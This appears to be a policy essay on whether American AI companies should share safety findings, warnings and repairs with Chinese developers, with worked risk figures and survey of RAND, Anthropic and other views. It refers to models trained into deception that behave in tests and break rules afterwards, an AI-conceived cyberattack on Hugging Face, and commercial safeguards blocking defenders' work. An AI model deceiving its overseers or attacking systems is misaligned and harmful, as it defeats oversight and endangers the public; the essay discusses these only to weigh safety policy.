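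Hirshleifer found that when contributions are voluntary, the shortfall is usually smaller for weakest-link goods than for best-shot goods. On the island, for example, a farmer who neglects his stretch of wall floods his own fields, so he cannot leave the work to his neighbours. But if the island needed only one lighthouse, each farmer could wait for somebody else to build it. For AI, this suggests that too few companies will search for safety findings, but that any company with a finding has a selfish reason to help careless rivals use it. Anomaly similarly notes that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to contribute to the stability of the others.

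Anomaly also criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good too far. He thinks the idea is useful because it picks out results that everybody can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Preventing a loss of control probably passes that test, but making a Chinese model follow its developers' instructions more reliably may not, because some Americans would see that as a gain for a rival power.

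### How much one careless developer matters

Suppose five developers are each training a model that could cause the same global catastrophe. Two careful developers each have a 2% chance of causing it, and three less careful ones each have a 10% chance. These figures are invented. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five avoid the catastrophe is 0.98² × 0.90³, or about 70.0%, which leaves a 30.0% chance that at least one of them causes it.

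Suppose one of the careful developers discovers a repair that halves the risk for any developer that uses it. The overall risk falls to 28.6% if only the two careful developers use the repair, and to 17.7% if only the three others do. Even if the careful developers eliminated their own risk, the overall risk would still be 27.1%.

It is unrealistic to assume that developers fail independently, because they copy one another's methods and may share the same hidden flaw. At one extreme, their failures overlap fully, so anything that would cause a careful developer to fail would also cause every less careful one to fail. The overall risk then equals the least careful developer's risk, and Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applies exactly. At the other extreme, no two developers would ever fail together, and the overall risk is the sum of their individual risks.

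| Who uses the repair | Independent failures | Fully overlapping failures | Failures that never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.0% | 10% | 34% |
| The two careful developers | 28.6% | 10% | 32% |
| The three less careful developers | 17.7% | 5% | 19% |
| All five | 16.0% | 5% | 17% |

For the same individual risks, any other pattern of dependence gives a figure between these extremes. In all three cases, sharing the repair with the less careful developers reduces the danger far more than keeping it. But the repair could itself create dependence, because if all five developers rely on it and it has an undiscovered flaw, they might all fail for the same reason.

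The result depends more on which developers are riskier. American companies have the most capable models, so the 10% figure may belong to them. If the two leaders each have a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and the three followers each have 2%, the overall risk is 23.8%. If sharing findings halved the followers' risk, the overall risk would fall only to 21.4%, whereas it would fall to 15.1% if the leaders halved their own risk through safety work.

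Analysts at the Center for American Progress think Beijing probably fears a rushed American release more than anything its own laboratories might build. If Beijing is right, Americans have as much reason to want Chinese findings as to send their own.

The example also assumes that the recipients would use the repair, which is uncertain for Chinese firms, and that receiving it would not make their models more dangerous in some other way, as critics of sharing dual-use findings fear.

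### If China gives nothing back

The Center for American Progress analysts would prefer a joint commitment to publish. But they think the United States might want to share some safety practices with the whole world even if China did not reciprocate, because doing so might make Chinese models less likely to escape control.

China may well not share findings in return, at least about its own failures. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy researcher Kendra Schaefer says China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that, after a major AI security incident there, it would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

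In the worked example, however, Americans do not need anything in return. Once all five developers use the repair, the overall risk falls from 28.6% to 16.0%, even if the three recipients never publish anything themselves. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to supply it regardless of what others contribute. They also describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state invests too little money in safety because it fears that its competitors will spend theirs on weapons or economic growth. That dilemma mainly concerns expensive new research. A company spends much less when it shares research it has already done, though sharing could still hurt the company if it helps a rival overtake it.

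Publishing the fix for deception first still has a drawback, because American negotiators cannot then trade it for something they want, such as an account of a Chinese accident. But Chinese laboratories may keep using the faulty training method while the negotiators wait for a trade.

The analysts hope for a further benefit if Chinese firms build the published research into their open-weight models. According to the Trivium podcast, roughly 70% of the models on Hugging Face that people made by modifying another model start from a Chinese one. A Chinese laboratory that used the deception repair could therefore protect American firms that build on its models, at least until somebody trained the repair away.

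Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse a breach when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack code that staff needed to submit, so they used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. The article cites this as evidence that a zero-sum view of AI ties with China can harm American security.

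The episode shows that Americans can benefit from a good Chinese model. It is weaker evidence that they benefit whenever Chinese models adopt American safety practices, since the American safeguards were the obstacle here. The Center for American Progress proposal avoids some of this problem by leaving out safeguards against misuse, because a well-aligned model can still agree to read attack code for a defender.

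Dual-use research is a harder problem for the proposal. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can separate some safety work from work that makes models more capable. Their examples include monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms. But they think developers cannot easily do this with technical alignment research or reliability improvements. The Center for American Progress analysts would therefore publish the kind of work that advocates of withholding findings worry about most. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, or protocols for disclosing only part of a finding, could let developers share safety advances without revealing sensitive details.

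### Showing China the Hugging Face attack

Supporters of sharing also want to tell China about accidents. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote about the Hugging Face attack in *Fortune* a week after OpenAI disclosed it. Toner (2026) called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed. She wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident, and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent one.

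The Center for American Progress report quotes Toner's view that "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. She considers the attack by far the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The think tank's analysts turned her suggestion into a plan for the September talks. American officials would open with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions from the Chinese delegation.

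Chinese developers may lack comparable evidence of their own. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. According to the Korea Times column, he suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. A detailed American account might persuade some of them that the risks are real without their having to speed up first.

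Chinese officials could suspect an ulterior motive for sharing safety findings. Beijing has called some American warnings "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development as a "self-serving bid for profit". But an account of the Hugging Face attack should be harder to dismiss than a prediction, because the attack has already happened and the account embarrasses the American company responsible.

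Chinese readers can already learn a good deal about the attack from what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, however, Beijing expects cyber threats to reach China eventually but does not yet feel much urgency about them. A briefing would let Chinese specialists ask about what the published accounts leave out, though American officials would have to be careful with details that could help someone repeat the attack.

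### What a company owes to people abroad

Unlike the practical argument, the moral argument would still apply if a Chinese accident could hurt only people in China. It belongs to the cosmopolitan tradition, which holds that every person's life matters equally, whatever their nationality. Gardels compares the Venice meeting with the work of scientists who responded to a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. Einstein and Russell asked people on both sides of the Cold War to warn of nuclear danger "as human beings" rather than as members of a nation.

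Suppose a driver sees that a bridge has collapsed. She ought to flag down the next car, wherever it is registered, because its passengers are in grave danger and warning them takes little effort. An AI company that discovers the deception flaw has to warn the developer, as the carmaker had to warn its competitor, but it does so for the sake of the people at risk. Their nationality does not affect how much danger they are in or how easily the company can help.

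A rival's misconduct, such as distillation, does not cancel the duty to share a safety finding, because that duty is owed to the people the rival's model endangers. A driver would still have to stop a bus heading into danger even if the bus's owner had once cheated her.

The comparison works best for warnings. The deception repair took months of work, and giving it away is more like lending the bus company an engineer to rebuild the bridge. An AI company could reasonably ask for payment or public funding for such a repair, unless it had helped cause the danger, for example by recommending the faulty training method to others. The duty might require the company to tell each affected developer about the safeguard bypass privately, because criminals could use the bypass if the company published it.

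Most people also believe they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in an influential paper, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), that these special duties are a way of dividing up duties that everyone has to everyone. All the bathers on a beach have a reason to help a drowning swimmer, but they would get in each other's way if they all tried, so it is better to make a lifeguard responsible. States similarly take responsibility for their own citizens because this usually protects people better than if everybody tried to look after everybody else. On this view, an American's life is worth no more than a Chinese person's, even to another American.

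Goodin also pointed out that states sometimes treat their own citizens worse than foreigners. A government may conscript its citizens, for instance, but not foreigners living abroad. Such examples make it harder to see citizenship simply as a reason to favour one's own side.

Goodin's account gives an American company some reason to tell the US government first and to leave protecting people in China to Beijing. But he also held that when a state cannot or will not protect the people assigned to it, the responsibility falls back on everyone else. Beijing cannot protect anyone from a flaw it has never heard of. A beachgoer who sees a swimmer go under behind the lifeguard's back should shout, even though rescue is the lifeguard's job.

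His account therefore supports giving China the deception warning, although the company might send it to the Chinese authorities rather than to a laboratory. It gives less support for sharing the fix, because once Beijing knows about the flaw, it can tell its own laboratories to stop using the training method or to look for a fix of their own.

Some philosophers disagree with Goodin and think that shared citizenship matters in itself, as friendship does. Even if they are right, it would be hard to justify withholding a warning when foreigners' lives depend on it and giving it requires almost no sacrifice from Americans. The case is harder if telling a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans, perhaps because the laboratory would pass the finding to the Chinese military. Both Goodin and his critics could then accept that the company has a serious reason to keep the finding from that laboratory.

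## The case for withholding findings from adversary-state developers

People who want to withhold safety findings from Chinese laboratories mostly fear that the laboratories would use the findings to build stronger models, catch up with American companies or serve the Chinese state. Some add that firms that copied American models have no right to American help. These arguments mainly concern technical findings, such as the deception repair. Two of the main sources of these arguments, the American research organisation RAND and the developer Anthropic, also support some safety talks with China.

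### Safety methods that raise capability

Many methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that working with China even on safety could help China compete with the United States and give it abilities it might one day use against Americans and their allies. RAND also thinks the United States clearly leads China in technical safety, so the United States would share more than it learned.

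Some methods serve both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get better ratings. The procedure works whatever the raters prefer. Developers can also repurpose safety work. RAND's example is a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which a developer could use to train that ability into a model. A developer could use the pathogen test in the same way.

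Safety research can also lead to ideas with uses beyond safety. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a model, largely so that people can check whether it is safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired model designs that were more efficient but no safer. Efficient designs are especially useful to developers short of computing power, as Chinese firms are under American chip controls.

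The deception repair raises capability more simply, by making the model more reliable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right in a task with 30 independent steps. It has about a 21% chance of completing the task without a mistake. If the repair raises the chance for each step to 98%, the chance of completing the task rises to about 55%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails at long tasks into one that succeeds more often than not, in military hacking as much as in accounting.

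A method given to a Chinese company could well reach the Chinese military. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that the military already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

The best objection to withholding findings is that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway. RAND concedes some truth in this but argues that a technical lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how long it would delay Chinese researchers and how much that delay would matter.

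Anthropic argues in its own paper that talent, data and better algorithms are of no use without enough computing power, and that a shortage of chips holds Chinese laboratories back. If so, one more training method would not help them much. But Anthropic also says better algorithms multiply computing power, so a method that made training far more efficient could still be valuable to a laboratory with few chips.

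The argument for withholding findings is much weaker for warnings. A laboratory that learns only that a training practice produces deception can stop using it, but gains no new method. RAND itself recommends keeping to less technical subjects, such as how to manage risk, which abilities should cause alarm, and how to report incidents. It thinks Americans could learn something in return, because all three of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

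### A lead that buys time

Another argument is that American companies can take time to be careful only while they are ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. If the United States and China are neck and neck, he said, each will keep pushing forward because AI has so much economic and military value. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its own models safe and still be ahead.

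Anthropic developed the argument in May 2026. It thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects that in a closer race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also wants democracies to reach dangerous abilities first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first use of a system that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own.

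The size of the lead became more important in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but he would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) both describe this condition. Under it, a six-month lead allows at most six months of delay. If the deception repair saved a Chinese laboratory a month of work, the Americans could delay by at most five months.

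People outside the companies make similar arguments. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. But he was discussing chips, and a country can restrict chips while publishing safety research.

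Whether a lost month matters more than a safer Chinese laboratory depends on who is more likely to cause an accident. Suppose the two careful developers in the previous section's example are American and the three less careful ones are Chinese. With the repair, each American developer has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and sharing it cuts each Chinese developer's chance from 10% to 5%. If the developers fail independently, sharing does more harm than good only if the lost month raises each American developer's risk from 1% to more than about 8.7%, which seems unlikely for a single month.

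The answer changes if American developers are the more dangerous group. Suppose each American developer's risk is 5% even with the repair, and sharing cuts each Chinese developer's risk from 2% to 1%. The lost month then cancels the benefit if it raises each American developer's risk to just 6.4% or so. Americans who think their own companies pose the greater danger therefore have more reason to protect the lead.

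These sums leave out Amodei's greatest fear other than an accident, that Chinese projects could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States should keep up with China but finds this claim vague. He asks which ability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as AI, and a lead on a benchmark may vanish when the next model comes out.

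The Cipher Brief opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* similarly denies that AI has any single threshold that would give one country a decisive or permanent advantage. It puts the American lead at only two to three months, less than most of the measurements described earlier. A lead this small can support sharing, because the Americans have less time to protect, or withholding, because a shared method that saves a Chinese laboratory one month would use up a third to a half of the lead.

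American companies also have a commercial interest in warning about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have used the idea of a race to seek lighter regulation and military contracts, but acknowledges that some who promote the idea sincerely believe it. Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms it wants to hold back, which is a reason to check its claims about them carefully but does not make the lead argument wrong.

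Warnings might help preserve the American lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it, which is the danger Amodei wants chip controls to prevent. In the model, however, the trailing country stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, not when it has fewer chips. A credible report that a common training practice makes models deceptive could lead it to believe this.

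A very large lead could also be dangerous in itself. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently second.

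### What Amodei would share

Amodei wants democracies to lead and the United States to keep its export controls, but in the ChinaTalk interview he said he hoped Anthropic's research on interpretability and on supervising AI systems would spread everywhere, including to China. "I'd be happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods," he said.

Amodei's later essays are less direct about Chinese companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Regulators in the coalition would learn from each other how to measure and reduce AI's risks. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but China would start outside this exchange because countries would first have to meet the coalition's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression.

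The last of the three steps in his September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments. He supported it "to the extent this is possible" and stressed that compliance would be hard to verify. According to the New Indian Express column, he set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. One middle level was a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems, which he modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their missiles.

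The column objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. It also notes that the essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei also asked for a crackdown on chip smuggling, measures against unauthorised distillation, and a lead "as large as possible".

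In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the new incident channel. He also described his founding strategy for Anthropic, a "Race to the Top" in which safety innovations, once published, "could be adopted by other companies". He did not mention Chinese companies there. In the earlier interview, he had said that this kind of competition works among Western companies because one law can bind them all, and that he did not think it was possible between the United States and China.

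Amodei's position is consistent if chips matter much more than methods. A Chinese laboratory could read everything Anthropic publishes about alignment and still lack the computing power to overtake it. RAND worries more about the methods. Even in his friendliest remark, Amodei does not accept a duty to share, because a company can be glad that a rival copies its published work without owing that rival its future findings.

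KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions for containing China. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cited research on how people respond to negative descriptions of adversaries and argued that the essay's framing of China could make Western publics less willing to cooperate. Chinese engineers may trust a safety warning less when it comes from a company that is also campaigning to restrict their access to chips.

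The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, similarly combines the two aims. It wants to extend the lead, and it also wants the US government to use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress.

### Better brakes and faster driving

Even a safety fix that gives China no new capability could increase the danger, because people may take more risks when they feel safer. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". It notes that American officials once decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep the weapons closer to ready for use. A Chinese government that trusted its AI more might likewise put it in charge of power grids or weapons.

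Whether this cancels the benefit depends on the numbers. Suppose Chinese utilities run a model at 100 power stations, and each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of the model causing a serious accident, for an expected 0.1 accidents per year. A repair then cuts the risk at each station by 20%.

| Stations using the model | Expected accidents per year without the repair | Expected accidents per year with the repair |
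|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 110 | 0.110 | 0.088 |
| 125 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 150 | 0.150 | 0.120 |

If the utilities respond to the repair by using the model at 125 stations, an increase of 25%, the expected number of accidents returns to its original level. At 150 stations it is 20% higher than before the repair. In general, a repair that cuts the risk per use by a fraction *r* leaves total risk unchanged when use grows by *r*/(1 − *r*). Use would have to double to offset a repair that halves the risk per use, and grow tenfold to offset one that removes 90% of it. The argument is therefore stronger against small improvements than against large ones.

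New uses may also be more dangerous than old ones. Suppose the number of power stations stays at 100, but the repair leads the army to install the model in five missile-warning systems, each with a 4 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per year. Those five systems add 0.02 expected accidents a year and cancel the whole benefit of the repair, although use has grown by only 5%. RAND has a similar worry, that a slightly safer but still unreliable system could be put to military use and set off a crisis.

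However, growth in the model's use counts against the repair only if the repair causes it. The Chinese government is already pushing for rapid adoption through its "AI+" initiative, and *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) describes Chinese policymakers as more focused on spreading AI through the economy than on a distant loss of control. If the utilities were going to use the model at 150 stations anyway, withholding the repair would leave the expected number of accidents at 0.15 instead of cutting it to 0.12.

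The same reasoning applies to American companies, which also release more products when their models become more reliable, yet few people would conclude that they should refuse to use their own repairs. Anyone singling out China would have to show that Chinese institutions are more likely to respond to a repair by taking reckless risks, or that their new uses of the repaired models would be more dangerous to outsiders.

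A warning should usually discourage riskier use, because it shows that a system is less safe than it seemed. A Chinese utility that read the deception warning, for instance, might reconsider using AI in its power stations. However, RAND suggests that some non-technical cooperation could also encourage riskier use. Advice on managing risk, for example, could reassure officials who had been holding back.

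### Models that obey repressive governments

An aligned model does what its developers intend, and some developers may intend to help a government oppress people. RAND points out that human feedback can train a model to express either a commitment to freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. According to Chan, Chinese officials worry about chatbots saying the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, or helping to start a mass movement that could bring down the Party. They would welcome a method that made models follow rules more reliably.

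Anthropic's more serious concern is that AI could replace the people who carry out repression. A dictator needs police officers to watch citizens and soldiers to fire on crowds, and some of them may refuse. Amodei warns similarly in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. He was writing about any government, including that of the United States, and suggested that judges or a legal panel should be able to switch such systems off, a safeguard an autocrat would be unlikely to accept.

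The deception repair could add to this danger. A government might hesitate to give weapons to a model that follows its rules during tests and breaks them afterwards. Once the repair removes that problem, the government has one less reason to keep human soldiers.

But a disobedient model would not necessarily protect dissidents or the rest of the public. If a government used the deceptive model in the example to control drones anyway, the model might attack protesters, the government's own troops or people in another country. Keeping Chinese models unreliable in the hope of limiting repression therefore means accepting a greater risk of losing control of them.

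Withholding the repair would also do little to reduce existing repression. Anthropic's paper describes how security agencies in Xinjiang use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance, none of which required the deception repair. Most new public-facing models in China must pass government tests before release, as Chan notes, so Chinese developers already have ways to make chatbots follow political rules. The argument for withholding is stronger for future systems that could replace large numbers of police officers or soldiers, because they would need to be far more dependable.

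The safeguard bypass raises a similar problem, because it might also get a Chinese model to discuss Tiananmen Square. If an American company told Zhipu about the bypass, Zhipu could stop criminals from using it to get help with a cyberattack, but would probably also stop citizens from using it to read about their own history.

### Firms accused of copying

The last argument concerns how Chinese firms have behaved. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six of them of distillation. KPBS reports that their advisory described "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from systems including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claims, saying that many AI companies use distillation and accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly.

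Anthropic had already made similar charges in a May paper, accusing Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It called this industrial espionage but also suggested legislation to clarify that such distillation is illegal, so the legal position is less clear. By mid-September, according to NDTV, the Trump administration had held back from imposing sanctions or Entity List restrictions over distillation.

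If the accusation is true, a firm has taken a competitor's work by fraud and shown that it may not respect limits on how it uses what it receives. Developers who share findings depend on one another to respect such limits. It would also be strange for the firm to demand further help from the competitor it defrauded. Free help might encourage more copying, because a firm could save money by copying American capabilities and then rely on American safety research to fix whatever went wrong.

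This is a good reason to deny the firm favours, such as a free repair, a private explanation of the repair from the engineers who wrote it, or notice before publication. But the firm cannot forfeit a warning about its model, because that warning is owed to the people the model endangers.

A large company that knows a model was built partly on copied work, and buys it to save money, arguably shares some of the blame. An ordinary person who uses the model through somebody else's app shares much less, and a bystander harmed by a pathogen or a cyberattack shares none.

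Copying can even make a warning more important. If a chemical company steals a competitor's formula for a cleaning product, and the competitor later discovers that the product explodes in hot weather, the competitor has every right to sue. But it also has better reason than anyone to expect explosions in the thief's warehouse, and it should warn the thief's neighbors. Amodei told ChinaTalk that distilled models tend to share the mannerisms of the models they copy. They might share hidden faults too. A company that believes Moonshot copied its model should therefore worry more that Moonshot's model shares any fault it finds in its own.

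Secretly withholding warnings would also do little to deter copying, because a firm cannot fear losing a warning it does not know exists. A company could announce in advance that it will never warn firms caught distilling its models, but that would threaten those firms' users and neighbours as much as the firms themselves. Closing the fraudulent accounts, suing, or asking the government for sanctions would target the copying firm more directly.

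## The case for deciding by the finding, not by the recipient

Some researchers would look at what a finding contains before asking who would receive it. They think an American company could safely give some findings to any developer, including Zhipu, and should give others to almost nobody, even in the United States. The deception warning would belong in the first group, and the answer key to the pathogen test in the second.

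### Four risks and four research areas

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of safety research rival countries could do together. The twenty-two authors include Yoshua Bengio and two researchers from RAND. They name four ways in which such cooperation could go wrong:

- It could advance AI capabilities in general, including harmful ones.
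- It could improve the rival's capabilities relative to the leader's.
- It could expose other secrets. Researchers who want to know whether AI could attack a country's computer networks, for example, may need to know where those networks are weak.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

They then rated each risk for four research areas in which people had already proposed or begun international cooperation.

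| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

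Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. A developer might claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, or with no more than an agreed amount of computing power. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Rivals can similarly limit verification to properties they all already know about, so it gives nobody much help in building a better model.

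Verification still carries some risk. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its owner protects the building. A country that helps write the verification software might hide a flaw in it that lets the country fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders who find such flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or a common definition of an AI incident. They rank best because writing one mostly means agreeing on wording for what both sides already know. The researchers' main worry is that states and companies sometimes steer international standards to suit themselves.

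Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for running safety experiments. A rival could use the same computers to train a dangerous model. Some infrastructure is much less sensitive, such as Inspect, a general program that Britain's AISI developed for testing models.

Sharing evaluations, or tests, can help a rival improve its models. A good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, because a weaker effort could miss a dangerous ability, and the techniques for doing this also make models more useful. Researchers discovered, for instance, that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers later built that instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber dangers can also contain specialist knowledge that governments want to protect.

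None of the sixteen ratings is worse than moderate, but the researchers chose areas where cooperation already looked plausible. They did not rate training methods that make models better behaved, or specific weaknesses in safeguards, so their table doesn't cover the deception repair or the safeguard bypass. They also examined the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because a rival learns little new from them, whereas a company with an urgent discovery needs to tell its rival something new.

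They were writing about joint research, which is riskier in some ways than sending a report. A Chinese laboratory that receives a document about deception gets no access to the sender's computers and no chance to plant a backdoor. The main risk of a one-way message is that its contents could help the recipient catch up or reveal something else that should stay secret.

### Mutual interest and selective sharing

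A few weeks later, a larger group reached a similar view in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than a hundred participants from eleven countries. Its contributors, who took part as individuals, include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Drawing on Bucknall and colleagues, the paper describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely in their own interest. Similarly, Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety, because a crash harms both.

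The contributors' first example is a carefully defined risk threshold, such as the level of help with cyberattacks at which a developer should stop and add safeguards. They also think a company or country might want to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. But they warn that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive. They therefore divide a single test into parts, so that a company could publish the score that should cause alarm, and the fact that a model had reached it, while keeping secret the techniques that got the model there.

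The aircraft comparison fits Mistral better than Zhipu, because Boeing and Airbus are based in allied countries and neither has much reason to fear that a safety bulletin will strengthen an enemy's army. The idea of mutual interest also leaves out the hardest cases, where sharing a finding would protect many people but put the company at some disadvantage. A duty matters in those cases because a company doesn't need one to do what already suits it.

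Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, had proposed "selective information sharing" three years earlier. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared AI developers to people racing across a minefield in which one explosion could kill them all. He would share some things widely, including techniques that had made models safer, but would show demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous a system was only to selected people. He would not share anything that let a hacker run the dangerous system.

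Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, wrote that a leading company should produce public goods, including evidence about whether misalignment is a real danger and which remedies work. But he expected information about avoiding misalignment to overlap with information about building powerful AI. Evidence about the size of the danger would also reveal how powerful the leading systems were becoming, and might make a reckless developer race harder.

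For these mixed cases, Karnofsky suggested sharing the finding privately with "cautious" developers, meaning those likely to make major efforts against misalignment. His proposal therefore depends on the recipient as well as the finding. It would not automatically exclude Chinese laboratories, since a careful firm in Beijing might qualify. He left open how to decide which developers are cautious.

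### Sheehan's test

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons and tell the other about emerging threats and ways to test for them. He admits that testing for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. But as a rule of thumb for dual-use findings, he thinks that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

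Sheehan gives no formula, but his example implies one. Let *A* be the loss that Americans should expect over some period from accidents with the rival's models, if the rival never gets the technique. Let *K* be the strategic loss they would suffer over the same period if the rival's capability doubled. Suppose that both losses are proportional, so that a model 25% safer causes 25% less accident loss, and a 2% gain in capability causes 2% of the loss from a doubling. Americans should then share the technique when

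0.25*A* > 0.02*K*, which is the same as *K* < 12.5*A*.

They should share it unless doubling the rival's capability would hurt them more than twelve and a half times as much as the accidents they expect. In general, a technique that cuts accident losses by a fraction *s* and raises capability by a fraction *c* passes the test when *K*/*A* is less than *s*/*c*.

Three officials might accept Sheehan's percentages and still disagree about what to do. The losses below are in invented units.

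| Official | Accident loss *A* | Strategic loss *K* | Benefit, 0.25*A* | Cost, 0.02*K* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears accidents | 100 | 500 | 25 | 10 | Share |
| Thinks accidents unlikely | 10 | 500 | 2.5 | 10 | Withhold |
| Fears accidents, but fears China more | 100 | 2,000 | 25 | 40 | Withhold |

The officials still disagree about how likely a Chinese accident is, how far it would spread and what China would do with a stronger model, but no longer about the technique itself. Nobody has measured *A* or *K*. *K* would be enormous if Amodei is right to fear that an autocracy could dominate democracies militarily, and smaller if Bauschard is right to doubt it. *A* also depends on moral views, because an official who counts only American victims gets a smaller *A* than one who gives Chinese and American lives equal weight.

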